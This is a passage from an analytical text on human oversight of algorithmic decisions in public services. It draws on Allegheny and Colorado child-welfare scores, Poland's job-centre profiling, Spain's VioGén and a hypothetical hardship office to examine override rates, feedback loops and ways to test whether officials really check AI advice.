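The official can also go first, drafting a decision with reasons that the AI then checks for problems. The AI might list a document that the draft ignores, a figure that conflicts with the register, or a similar application that the office decided differently. The official answers each objection, then keeps or changes her decision. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of critique from presenting information and from recommending a decision. The paper maps design choices but reports no experiment, so the case for using AI as a critic still rests mostly on argument.

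The argument for a critic is that the official forms her own view and gets something specific to check. If she had drafted a refusal for Mrs Brandt and the critic commented that "the landlord's letter mentions arrears that the draft does not discuss", she would go back to the file. If the critic only recommended granting the application, she would have to guess why.

Having an AI object to officials' drafts helps only if enough of its objections are sound. Suppose officials write 10,000 drafts, of which 8,000 are right and 2,000 are wrong. If the AI objects to 60% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the right ones, officials receive 1,200 sound objections and 800 unsound ones. If they then correct half of the wrong drafts the AI objected to and introduce mistakes into 5% of the right ones it objected to, they remove 600 mistakes and add 40, which raises accuracy from 80% to 85.6%. If the AI objected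 to 40% of the right drafts instead, officials would receive 3,200 unsound objections and might reasonably stop reading the AI's objections.

### Learning from corrections

To retrain the AI on what officials know, the hardship office could proceed as follows:

1. An official corrects a fact or a recommendation and notes which document shows the mistake.
2. A colleague who did not handle the application confirms or rejects the correction.
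3. The office collects confirmed corrections for some months, then retrains the AI.
4. It tests the new version on applications that an expert panel has decided and that played no part in the training.
5. It installs the new version only if it does better, overall and for each kind of application, and it keeps the old one in case of trouble.

If Mrs Brandt's official notes that hotel cleaners' hours usually recover within a month, and the colleague doesn't review the note, the AI might learn to predict that every cleaner's hardship will be short-lived.

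### How feedback goes wrong

The selective labels problem from the bail trial also distorts training. The office may later discover that an applicant it paid had undeclared income, but unless a refused applicant appeals, it rarely learns that she lost her home. So an AI trained on discovered mistakes will get many examples of wrongful grants and few of wrongful refusals, and will become stricter. Deferral makes this worse because no official opens the 6,000 applications the AI keeps, so the 300 it gets wrong produce no corrections.

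Officials' biases also enter the training data. An official who doubts the word of applicants with foreign names will "correct" more decisions in their favor, and the AI can't distinguish these corrections from sound ones. A colleague's review removes the bias only if the colleague doesn't share it.

A less obvious fault is that the AI's advice influences the corrections from which it later learns. Suppose the office treats each final decision as the right answer, and compare careful officials with hurried ones:

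| | Careful officials | Hurried officials |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's 1,500 mistakes they catch | 40% | 10% |
| Share of its 8,500 right results they reverse | 5% | 1% |
| AI mistakes that enter the training data as correct | 900 | 1,350 |
| Decisions on which officials and the AI agree | 8,975 | 9,765 |
| AI's apparent accuracy | 89.8% | 97.7% |
| AI's real accuracy | 85% | 85% |

The AI appears better when officials check its work less. A manager who sees a figure of 97.7% may give officials even less time for checking, and the next version of the AI will learn from even fewer corrections.

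To break this circle, the office can have officials decide a random share of applications without AI advice and evaluate the AI against those decisions. In training, it can also give more weight to decisions that officials recorded before they saw the AI's result. Neither step removes officials' biases, so the office still needs a panel to review some of the same files.

### The Allegheny tool

Researchers have closely studied how child protection staff in two American counties work with a risk score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether to screen in a report, which means sending an investigator to the family. State law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those of sexual abuse. Staff have discretion over the rest, including reports of neglect and parents' drug use. These discretionary reports made up 79% of referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny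 County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

Since August 2016, child welfare staff have had access to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to give a family a score from 1 to 20. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) describe the original procedure in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. A caseworker gathered information and made a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then reviewed the recommendation and the score and made the final decision. If the score for predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the screen labeled an investigation "mandatory", though a supervisor could still decide against one.

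In the first version, the county could observe only what followed the decision that staff had actually made for each child. One model was trained on children whom staff had screened out, and predicted whether someone would report them again. The other was trained on children whom staff had screened in, and predicted whether they would enter foster care.

The choice of which outcome to predict also matters. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an undated web page, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) states more exactly that the tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal. A removal order is an official decision, so if agencies watch some families more closely than others, those families may lose children more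 often at the same level of harm. The model will then learn that pattern along with the real risk.

### When the score was wrong

A technical fault let researchers see how staff handled wrong scores. Some database queries returned zeros instead of a family's real records, so some of the scores staff saw were too low and others too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen. They analysed 11,802 discretionary referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the county introduced the tool.

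Staff did use the scores. The overall share of referrals they investigated stayed at around 45%, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among referrals that deserved the mandatory label. Staff also noticed many of the errors. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score was too low and only about 30% of the others. Their suspicion was usually well placed, since investigators offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases they visited, compared with 15% of the rest.

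Staff were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all referrals that the screen marked mandatory, and 57% of those it marked mandatory by mistake. An unnecessary investigation can frighten a family, so these errors matter too.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff benefited from being able to open the records the tool had misread and from having learned the job without a score. That limits what the hardship office can conclude from their study. Mrs Brandt's payroll record is out of date in the register itself, so staff who open it won't find the correct data. The second advantage may also fade as new staff learn the job with the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had decided cases before the tool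 arrived. Closer agreement isn't necessarily worse, but it does mean newer staff make fewer independent corrections.

### The dispute over racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the Allegheny tool had decided alone. They first reported that staff had cut the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 20 percentage points under the tool alone to 9. The county then told them that it used a different dataset for its own analysis, and they redid the calculations. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, give these corrected figures:

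| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held up. Staff with the tool produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have alone, but almost the same gap as before they had it. Staff seem to have kept the tool from widening the disparity rather than used it to narrow the disparity.

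The hypothetical rule is also a slightly unfair test of the tool, because it selects every child with a score of 15 or more for investigation. That is 58% of all children, well above the share that staff investigated. A higher cut-off would have changed the gap. Even so, the rule would select Black children 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times for staff with the tool, so the larger number of investigations doesn't fully explain the difference.

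A conversation with one worker suggests how staff reduced the gap in investigations. She discounted a ten-year-old prison record because she thought it had no bearing on the family's present situation, according to a summary of the study by the research group GroupLens (2022). Such a gap does not prove discrimination, since one group of children may face greater risk, but an old prison sentence is weak evidence of present danger to a child.

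The accuracy results did not hold in the new data. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff with the tool for 46.5%. In the second, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. They add that these figures measure accuracy on the outcomes the tool predicts, while staff are trying to decide who needs an investigation now. The decision also affects the outcome, because an investigation may lead to the removal that the tool predicted.

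The county and its critics disagree about how well the tool has worked. The county's web page cites an ethical review that approved the tool partly because it improved accuracy. The impact evaluation that the county commissioned was more mixed. According to Cheng and colleagues, it found that accuracy rose for children whom staff investigated but may have fallen slightly for those they screened out. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that the tool made decisions more complex and left call screeners to reduce its biases. This objection is stronger if staff only correct the tool's biases, because they did not have to do so before the county bought it. It is weaker if the score also helps staff find children they would have missed. The Allegheny studies cannot establish whether it does.

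### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) offers better evidence on that question, from a similar tool in a Colorado county. It covers 4,681 children whose families were reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Consulting the score was voluntary, and the discussion notes record one in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

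The model used the family's history and other administrative data but not the new allegation, which only the team knew. The team also knew what the score predicted and which kinds of data went into it.

To measure harm, Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit, including injuries and drug exposure, into an index. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from 0.166 per child to about 0.13, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.068). The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the way they combined them. Most of the alternative combinations they tried gave similar results, and the weakest had a *p*-value of 0.10.

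Teams achieved this by choosing differently which families to investigate, using information that the score didn't contain. They didn't investigate more families overall, or more children with high scores. Children whom they screened out with the tool later came to less harm than those screened out without it, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they visited. Custody, siblings and recent changes came up more often in the notes when a score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score reduced the work of piecing together a family's past, so teams could focus more on the present allegation. The benefits were concentrated in complicated reports, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

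The findings on race are much less certain. When teams didn't have the score, their investigation rate for Black children with below-median risk was 60 percentage points higher than for other children with similar scores. When they had it, the rates were about the same. But the study included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. Differences in harm between richer and poorer children, and between other groups, also shrank, but not by a statistically significant amount. An earlier draft reported that result as highly significant because of a software error, which the current version corrects.

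Grimon and Mills conclude that teams with the score probably did better than the score would have done alone. The trial couldn't test this directly because the law didn't allow the algorithm to decide. They had to estimate what would have happened to children whom the teams screened out but the algorithm would have investigated, and that estimate depends on how much good an investigation does. For realistic values of that benefit, teams with the score did better than a rule built on assumptions that favour the algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant. There is fairly good evidence that the tool helped teams, but the evidence that teams with the score do better than the algorithm alone comes mostly from a model.

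### Sharing or oversight?

Both counties' systems were closer to strict oversight than to shared decision-making. People decided every discretionary case and used the score only as information. The Colorado model was trained on referrals made between 2010 and 2014, and Grimon and Mills describe no way for teams' disagreements to be fed back into it. In Allegheny, developers replaced the first version in 2018 and stopped using public assistance as a predictor. This was a form of feedback, but it came through a redesign after two years rather than from officials' corrections of individual cases.

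Influence was shared more evenly than authority. The mandatory label made it harder for staff to disagree with the Allegheny tool, and the rise from 58% to 71% suggests that they often went along with it. In Colorado, the score seems to have affected what teams discussed more than which number they acted on.

The Colorado trial is therefore encouraging for oversight, at least where officials have information that the tool lacks. It provides little evidence about systems that learn from their users. For the hardship office, it suggests limiting the AI to income registers and past payments, so that the official has a reason to read the applicant's letter. Grimon and Mills believe that restricting the model in this way helped, but they had no comparison group with a fuller model. An AI that could read the letter might have spotted Mrs Brandt's reduced hours itself.

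### Who answers for a joint mistake

Suppose the AI keeps Mrs Brandt's application under the deferral rule, refuses it, and she loses her flat. *Causal Responsibility Attribution* proposes asking whether officials alone would have made the same mistake, and whether the AI passed the case on:

| Did the AI pass the case on? | Would officials alone have made the mistake? | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
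| Yes | Yes | The official who decided |
| No | Yes | The AI and whoever designed the deferral rule |
| No | No | The AI and whoever designed the deferral rule |

Officials would be responsible for the 880 mistakes among the 4,000 deferred applications, and the AI and the rule's designer for the 300 mistakes among the rest. The designer would be blamed even for a mistake that an official would have made too. The argument is that a responsible system should always consider asking for help, whether or not the help would have worked.

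Blame for adopting deferral is a separate matter in the framework. It depends on how much deferral raises the probability of a mistake compared with officials alone, and is discounted if deferral saves money. In the hardship office, the probability falls from 20% to 11.8%, so the office bears no blame for adopting deferral. The office can therefore be right to introduce the rule and still be answerable to Mrs Brandt for what the rule did to her.

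The scheme needs adjusting before a public body could use it. An AI can't pay compensation or appear before a court, so its share of the responsibility has to fall on the office or the vendor. After the SCHUFA ruling, a vendor whose score largely determines the result may find it harder to argue that it only supplied a number. The scheme is also hard on officials. In its model, the person who receives a deferred case sees both the file and the AI's output, but she alone answers for the result, even if the output misled her or her manager gave her only four minutes to decide. A fairer rule would make the manager answer for mistakes that more time would probably have prevented.

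Retraining raises a problem that *Causal Responsibility Attribution* leaves for later research, since it doesn't cover sequences of decisions. For example, an official might make a mistaken correction in March, which a colleague confirms. The office retrains the AI in June, and in October the AI refuses a cleaner who should have been paid, although nobody did anything wrong that month. Turchi and colleagues note that tracing who contributed what is difficult in such systems but essential where somebody must justify the decision. The hardship office would have to record which version of the AI handled each application, which corrections went into that version, and who approved its release and the deferral threshold. With that record, an appeal body could find the March correction, and the office could reopen the other applications it affected.

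## Checking whether officials really decide

Such a record shows an appeal body which official signed a decision and which version of the AI advised her, but not whether she made up her own mind. To learn which mode it really runs in, the office has to know how often officials change the AI's results and whether they change the right ones. The best-known figures, from Poland and Spain, measure only how often officials make changes.

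### Poland's job centres

In 2014 Poland began scoring unemployed people to decide what help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, describes the system in *Poland*. Clerks in almost 350 towns and cities entered 24 data points about each person, and the software sorted people into three profiles. About two-thirds went into the second profile, which received most of the resources. Around 30% went into the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them.

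The government meant the tool to be advisory, and clerks could reject its result. Early statistics indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most clerks lacked the time to consider a decision in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned it.

In many job centres the computer's score in effect determined the decision, while in others clerks treated it as one part of a broader assessment. In Fragiadakis and colleagues' terms, the same software under the same rules was AI-centric in some towns and human-centric in others, so a national override rate averages over both and hides the difference.

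The override rate also leaves out some of the clerks' influence. When asking about a person's main obstacle to finding work, the clerk had to match the spoken answer to one of 22 options. She could change the data used for the score by choosing a different option, and this would not have been counted as an override.

*How Context Matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, argues that research on oversight has focused on the mental limits that lead people to rely too much on machines. It finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shape what frontline staff can do. Training clerks to recognise automation bias would not have given them more time or protected them from their supervisors.

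The Polish government abandoned the system in 2019, but not because of the low override rate. Poland's Supreme Audit Office had found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in a government evaluation 44% of job centres called it useless in their daily work. The ministry kept the algorithm secret until an administrative court ruled against the secrecy in 2016, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use.

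### Spain's VioGén

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the system calculates a risk level, and the level determines which protective measures the police must take. The Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) reports more than 7.1 million assessments since 2007.

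Officers can raise the automatic risk level but not lower it. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) cites a 2014 study that found officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, gives the same figure. In 2024 officials put it at about 95%, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Either officers' behaviour hardly changed in ten years or the later sources were repeating the 2014 study. According to a text in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, officers raise the risk level less often when they feel overworked.

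The 95% figure can't establish Eticas's conclusion that the police leave the decision to an algorithm. Officers gather the evidence and answer the questions, and under the ministry's current instructions they can redo the questionnaire until they send the case file to the court. An officer who hears from a neighbour about earlier threats can change an answer, and so the level, without overriding the algorithm. The remaining 5% also includes only officers who thought the level too low, because those who thought it too high had no way to record that.

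The most disturbing evidence against VioGén comes from a judicial review of the killings of 98 women whom police had assessed with the tool. The Star reports that 55 of them had scored as negligible or low risk. Because the review looked only at women who died, it doesn't show what share of all assessed women received those two levels. If 60% did, a score that carried no information would have produced about the same result. If 95% did, the tool gave higher levels to the women who were killed far more often than to assessed women overall.

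*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) presents an assessment that she and colleagues in Valencia completed in 2022. They found VioGén good at identifying low risk, since no further attack followed in the vast majority of cases it rated low risk. It was weaker at identifying high risk, since many women rated high risk were not attacked again either, probably in part because the police protected them. They urge caution in blaming the tool for missed homicides, because homicides are so rare that any attempt to predict them produces many false alarms. They mainly criticise the ministry for publishing too little data for outsiders to check the tool's accuracy or bias.

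VioGén is still in use, but an updated version, VioGén-2, replaced the original in October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), and new police instructions took effect in mid-2025. The new version has four risk levels, without the old "negligible" one. Officers can still raise the risk level but not lower it. They must also tell the woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, whereas in Eticas' audit only 35% of women knew their score. The 2014 study and the officials' 2024 estimate both predate VioGén-2, so neither shows how often officers override it.

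The regional government of Madrid has since asked for a thorough review of the questionnaires. It says that three of the last four women killed there since October 2025, allegedly by partners or former partners, had been rated low risk. Four deaths are too few to judge the tool by, but someone should still examine those files to see whether an officer had grounds to raise the level and, if so, why the officer didn't.

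### Britain's benefit reviews

In 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine learning model that helps choose which benefit claims to review for fraud and mistaken payments, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The claims are for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit. The department says its staff will always decide what happens to the selected claims.

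This leaves staff to decide the outcome of each review, but the model influences whom they review. Staff can't correct a mistake in a claim that nobody selects, and they can't undo the weeks of worry a review causes a claimant whose payments were right. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, said that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. If the new model did the same, these groups would face more reviews even if staff decided every review fairly. Claimants would struggle to show this, because the department keeps some of the model's criteria confidential.

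The Lab also says that only 21% of reviews find payment errors. IBTimes UK attributes the figure to the Lab's research but doesn't give the period, the sample or the definition of an error, and quotes no DWP figure that would confirm it. The department says the reviews saved £1.7 billion, but that doesn't show how often they find errors, so the 21% is unconfirmed. It also can't be used as the new model's success rate, because the article doesn't link those reviews to the trial.

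If the figure is right, 1,000 reviews find 210 errors and put 790 people through a review that finds none. Whether that is a good result depends on how common errors are. If 10% of all claims contain errors, the model's selection about doubles the reviewers' chance of finding one, but if 20% do, it hardly helps. The department could estimate the error rate by also reviewing some claims chosen at random.

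A figure of 21% would also suggest that staff don't treat the selection of a claim as proof that something is wrong. They would find no error in most of the claims they reviewed, whereas staff in Poland almost never departed from the computer's result. The model could still largely determine whom the department investigates.

### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose officials in the hardship office override 3% of the AI's recommendations, or 300 a year. How good that is depends on how many mistakes there were to correct:

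| AI's accuracy | AI's mistakes | Share that 300 overrides could correct at most | Mistakes left at best | Mistakes left at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 300 | 100% | 0 | 600 |
| 92% | 800 | 37.5% | 500 | 1,100 |
| 85% | 1,500 | 20% | 1,200 | 1,800 |

If an AI system's recommendations are wrong 3% of the time and officials override 3% of them, the officials could be correcting every mistake, or they could be reversing only correct recommendations and doubling the number of mistakes.

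The rate mixes two quantities. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *k* the share of wrong ones that officials catch and *f* the share of right ones that they reverse, then

override rate = *e* × *k* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the error rate *e* is 15%, officials who catch 20% of the mistakes and never reverse a correct result have an override rate of 3%. Officials who override 3% of recommendations at random have the same rate. Over 10,000 recommendations, the first group removes 300 mistakes, while the second removes 45 and adds 255.

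A target for overrides would make matters worse. If a manager required officials to override at least 5% of recommendations, officials could most easily comply by reversing a few borderline cases at the end of each week.

The office can have its expert panel check whether each of the 300 overrides was right, which would take about 300 hours. If the panel finds that 240 were right and 60 were wrong, officials' reviews removed a net 180 mistakes. The check would show whether the reviews did more good than harm, but not how many mistakes the officials missed.

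### Test cases with known mistakes

The office can measure what officials miss by mixing seeded test cases, which have a known wrong recommendation, in with the real ones. The AI's past mistakes make better tests than invented ones because officials will see similar mistakes in real cases. If the panel has already decided a sample of 1,600 applications, the sample contains about 240 such mistakes. The office changes the names and dates, adds the files to the normal queue and makes sure no letter goes out. Officials should know that the office runs these tests, but not which files are tests.

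If reviewers catch 35 of 100 seeded cases, the estimated catch rate is 35%, with a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100), or 4.8 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the true rate probably lies between 26% and 44%. That range includes 28%, the rate at which review corrects as many errors as it introduces if officials also reverse 5% of correct advice. With 400 seeded cases and the same catch rate, the margin shrinks to about 5 points.

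Offices can also check the catch rate against the override rate. If the AI makes 1,500 mistakes a year and officials catch 35% of them, they should override it at least 525 times. If an office counts only 300 overrides, the AI may have become more accurate, the test cases may be easier to spot than real mistakes, or officials may have worked out which files are tests.

Seeded cases can only contain mistakes that the office already knows about. No one would have built a test from a case like Mrs Brandt's before somebody noticed that the payroll register lags when working hours change. The office therefore still needs a random sample of real decisions. It also shouldn't use a handful of tests to rank its staff, because an official who catches 3 of 10 seeded cases could have a true catch rate between about 10% and 60%.

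Such testing has to be regular. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works, and warns that oversight without such assessment could even worsen the effect on the people concerned. The paper makes a legal argument and does not try out any particular test, so how often to test remains a matter of judgement.

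### Time, appeals and differences between officials

Several other signs are easier to check because the office already has most of the data. Its software can record how long each file stays open and which documents the official reads. The time alone proves little, since an official may leave a file open while she is away from her desk or close it quickly because the case is simple. But if she refused Mrs Brandt without opening the landlord's letter, she can't have weighed what was in it. The office can also compare how long officials take to agree with the AI and to override it. If overriding takes much longer, that would push them towards agreeing.

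Appeals can reveal mistakes that officials and the AI share. Suppose 200 of 4,000 refused applicants appeal and 80 succeed. The office can't conclude that 40% of all its refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases or good advice are more likely to appeal. Nor can it conclude that only 80 were wrong. It can learn more by comparing appeal success rates for refusals that the AI recommended and refusals that officials made against its advice. If the rate is much higher for the first kind, officials are probably accepting bad recommendations.

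This sign disappears if people can't appeal. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Polish rules gave unemployed people no right to challenge the computer's decision or demand human intervention, although many complained under general administrative law. Few appeals can also mean that applicants don't know what to challenge, as with the women who had never learned their VioGén score.

Differences in how often officials override the AI are informative if the office assigns files at random. Suppose two officials each handle 500 files, and one overrides the AI in 40 and the other in five. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, so at least one of them is overriding too often or too rarely. The panel can examine a sample of each official's files to see which. Similar rates don't prove that officials are reviewing files carefully, because they may all be skimming. Wilson and colleagues propose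 surveys of how often people override or follow AI, together with long-term observation of their daily work. Observation would help with the Polish problem, where one rule led to several local habits that no one could explain from the software's logs.

### Reliance that grows with use

A good result in the first month may not last. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on people who worked with AI over time. As use continued, people relied more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The paper is a short opinion piece without sample sizes or effect sizes, so it gives a reason to test for the problem but no estimate of its size.

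Asking officials whether they still check AI output carefully is unlikely to reveal whether they do. Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, cite research by Fernandes and others which found that as people relied more on generative AI, they detected fewer of its errors but remained as confident as before. People who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. A general course on AI might therefore leave officials no better at noticing their own lapses.

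Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has helped run VioGén since its early years, told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust its result. He sees this as partly a benefit, because the tool reduces the influence of officers' own prejudices. Experience may also teach people that a tool is usually right, which would make growing trust reasonable. A falling override rate can't show whether officials have learned when to trust the AI or have stopped checking its results.

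Repeated seeded tests can show whether officials are becoming less attentive. If officials catch the planted errors in 35 of 100 test cases in spring and 20 of 100 equally hard ones in autumn, the drop is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A drop from 35 to 28 would be only about one standard error, so the office should test again before it acts. It should also keep the difficulty of the cases constant. Otherwise, if an upgrade removes the AI's easy mistakes and only hard ones are left to test with, officials will look less attentive than before.

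Spatola recommends testing whether people can detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, and monitoring for over-reliance once it is in use. Deciding the random share of files without the AI's advice would also help officials stay in practice.

### When to change the mode

A low catch rate shows that the current arrangement isn't working, but how to change it depends on whether the AI or officials are more accurate. The AI is more accurate on applications that depend only on income, so a low catch rate there is a reason to let it decide, if the law permits. Officials are more accurate on the hardship clause, so a low catch rate there is a reason to give them more time or to withhold the AI's recommendation from them.

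Before it gives the AI more authority at a stage, the office could require that:

- the law allows it for this kind of decision;
- the AI makes less harmful mistakes than officials do on a recent random sample that officials decided without its advice;
- the panel's check of overrides shows that officials' reviews add little or do harm, even with enough time;
- officials will keep checking a random share of the AI's decisions, and applicants can get a wrong one corrected before it does lasting damage;
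- the office has written down the result that would end the arrangement.

Restricting the AI's role should require less evidence than expanding it. If a seeded test suggests that officials have stopped noticing wrongful refusals, the office can suspend the AI's recommendations on refusals while it investigates. Applicants then wait longer, but waiting usually does less harm than a wrongful refusal. In an emergency, waiting may do more harm, so the office should decide in advance which payments can't wait.

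Using an existing output for a new purpose should also require a fresh decision. Martínez Garay and her colleagues accept VioGén's many false alarms when the police use its risk levels to protect women, because protection hardly restricts the rights of the men accused. They would object much more strongly if judges automatically relied on the same levels to impose restrictive measures on those men. They did not find that judges generally do this, though judges may already take the levels into account. In the hardship office, a score may be accurate enough to sort applications into quick and full checks but far too crude to justify refusing one.

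Delegation should also be reversible, which takes more than a clause in the by-law. The office has to keep people who can decide applications without the AI, access to the original documents, and a contract that lets it switch the system off without losing its files. It also needs to know how many officials it would need to take the decisions back. If the AI decides 6,000 applications a year and each would take an official half an hour, the office needs 3,000 hours of officials' time a year, which it cannot restore quickly if it has already cut those posts.

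Someone must also be responsible for acting when the results are bad. DWP's permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, said that the department would consider alternatives if its model did not perform as expected, but IBTimes UK mentions no threshold for failure. The hardship office could extend its 3% threshold for selection to other stages, and require its head to restore the previous mode within two weeks if random checks overturn more than 3% of the AI's decisions in any quarter. In 400 checks, that would mean 13 or more. Since a sample can exceed 3% by chance, the rule should let her return the stage to the AI once a larger sample shows a rate of 3% or less.

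## Why departments want different arrangements

The hardship office can restore its previous mode within two weeks because it has kept officials who know the work. Other departments in the city may have no such officials, or may not want them back. The restaurant inspectorate might want the AI to choose which kitchens to visit, while child protection might want a caseworker to read each report before seeing a score. The city should find out why departments want different arrangements before it writes rules for all of them. A department may insist on human review because a mistake could injure a child, or because nobody has renegotiated an old software contract.

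### Little evidence on departments

There seems to be no published study comparing which modes several departments of one public body say they prefer. The closest is *Navigating power dynamics in the public sector through AI-driven algorithmic decision-making* (2025), based on 30 interviews in one large public institution. It describes tensions between operational managers, analysts who serve the whole organisation, and in-house analysts who know both the technology and the institution. The tensions are about who gains power from the AI, not how much the AI should decide.

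Other studies compare different groups or ask different questions. The Joint Research Centre's *What factors influence perceived artificial intelligence adoption by public managers?* reports a survey in seven EU countries on whether managers adopt AI at all. *A matter of perspective* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares managers with staff among 600 public employees in Taiwan.

*AI adoption in public administration* also uses an experiment to compare managers' willingness to introduce AI for internal management tasks with the willingness of employees without managerial duties to accept it. Most respondents were sceptical. They preferred AI that supports decisions to AI that makes them alone or shares in making them, which is closer to strict oversight than to shared decision-making. They were more hesitant about tasks that need interpersonal skills. Managers were slightly more willing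 than employees to give AI a large role, particularly in technical tasks.

If the same pattern holds for decisions about the public, a department that interviews families would want less AI than one that measures floor plans, even if both employed similar people. The experiment can't establish that the pattern holds there, because a decision in internal management may affect the employee herself, and she might judge AI differently when it decides about somebody else.

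A department's stated preference may also be one powerful person's preference. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, interviewed 16 people in three US agencies. One agency had built a risk score for screening reports of child maltreatment but did not use it because a director opposed it. According to a manager of the developers, the director had been a teenage parent from a minority group, and her family had once dealt with child services. She doubted the score would have helped her, but the manager believed it would have rated her family as extremely low risk.

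Leaders and developers in the study often thought frontline workers distrusted AI because they misunderstood it or feared for their jobs. The frontline workers talked about inconsistent data and the extra work of recording it for the model. One said that colleagues had tested a new tool without really judging it, perhaps because they lacked time or did not want to insult the developers. Only two frontline workers took part, too few to show how common these views are, but a city could easily misjudge what staff want if it asks only their heads of department.

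### What US federal officials said

In 2026, several US federal officials publicly disagreed about keeping a human in the loop. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports remarks by officials from the Department of Transportation, the Department of Energy and the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports a second event, in October, with officials from the Department of Agriculture and Customs and Border Protection.

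| Official | Post | Position | Work under discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankur Saini | Technology chief for several Transportation units | No option but to take people out of the loop for some uses | Document requests and other low-risk steps in inspecting road carriers |
| Rudolf Rojas | IT programme manager and security lead, Agriculture | Keeping a person in the loop is "untenable" | IT and network security |
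| Melody Bell | Acting director of an Energy business centre | Never take people "out of the equation" | The centre's work in general |
| Tiffany Swygert | Acting deputy director in Medicare's IT office | AI will never replace people | Work she calls "too complex" |
| Ajay Phogat | Senior adviser to the chief information officer, Customs | Keep people in the loop | IT security |

All five spoke at conferences, and neither report describes a department adopting such a view as policy. FedScoop says only that Transportation is considering the question and that keeping a human in the loop remains a risk management strategy across the federal government. Rojas said he "kind of" disagreed with the administration about regulating AI companies, so he was not speaking for his government on at least that point.

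The officials disagree less than the headlines suggest. Saini wants to hand over "benign decisions" and accepts that government must be able to explain its decisions. Swygert was talking about replacing staff, so she could let an AI agent request a missing document without contradicting herself. Bell's "never" doesn't describe all of Energy, which already uses AI instead of a large coding team to speed up reports on emergency operations. Rojas would let AI agents run unattended only with minimal privileges, a sound risk framework and continuous monitoring.

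### One department with several arrangements

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) offers a more useful comparison because its branches use AI differently. According to MeriTalk's *VA’s OIT Staff Saving 8 Hours a Week With AI, Official Says* (2026), more than 9,000 clinicians in the health branch use AI to take notes during appointments. The benefits branch uses automation to process claims.

Robert Orifici, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, told a House hearing in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim (FedScoop, *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*). Because he was describing the department's practice to Congress, his statement is better evidence of policy than a conference remark.

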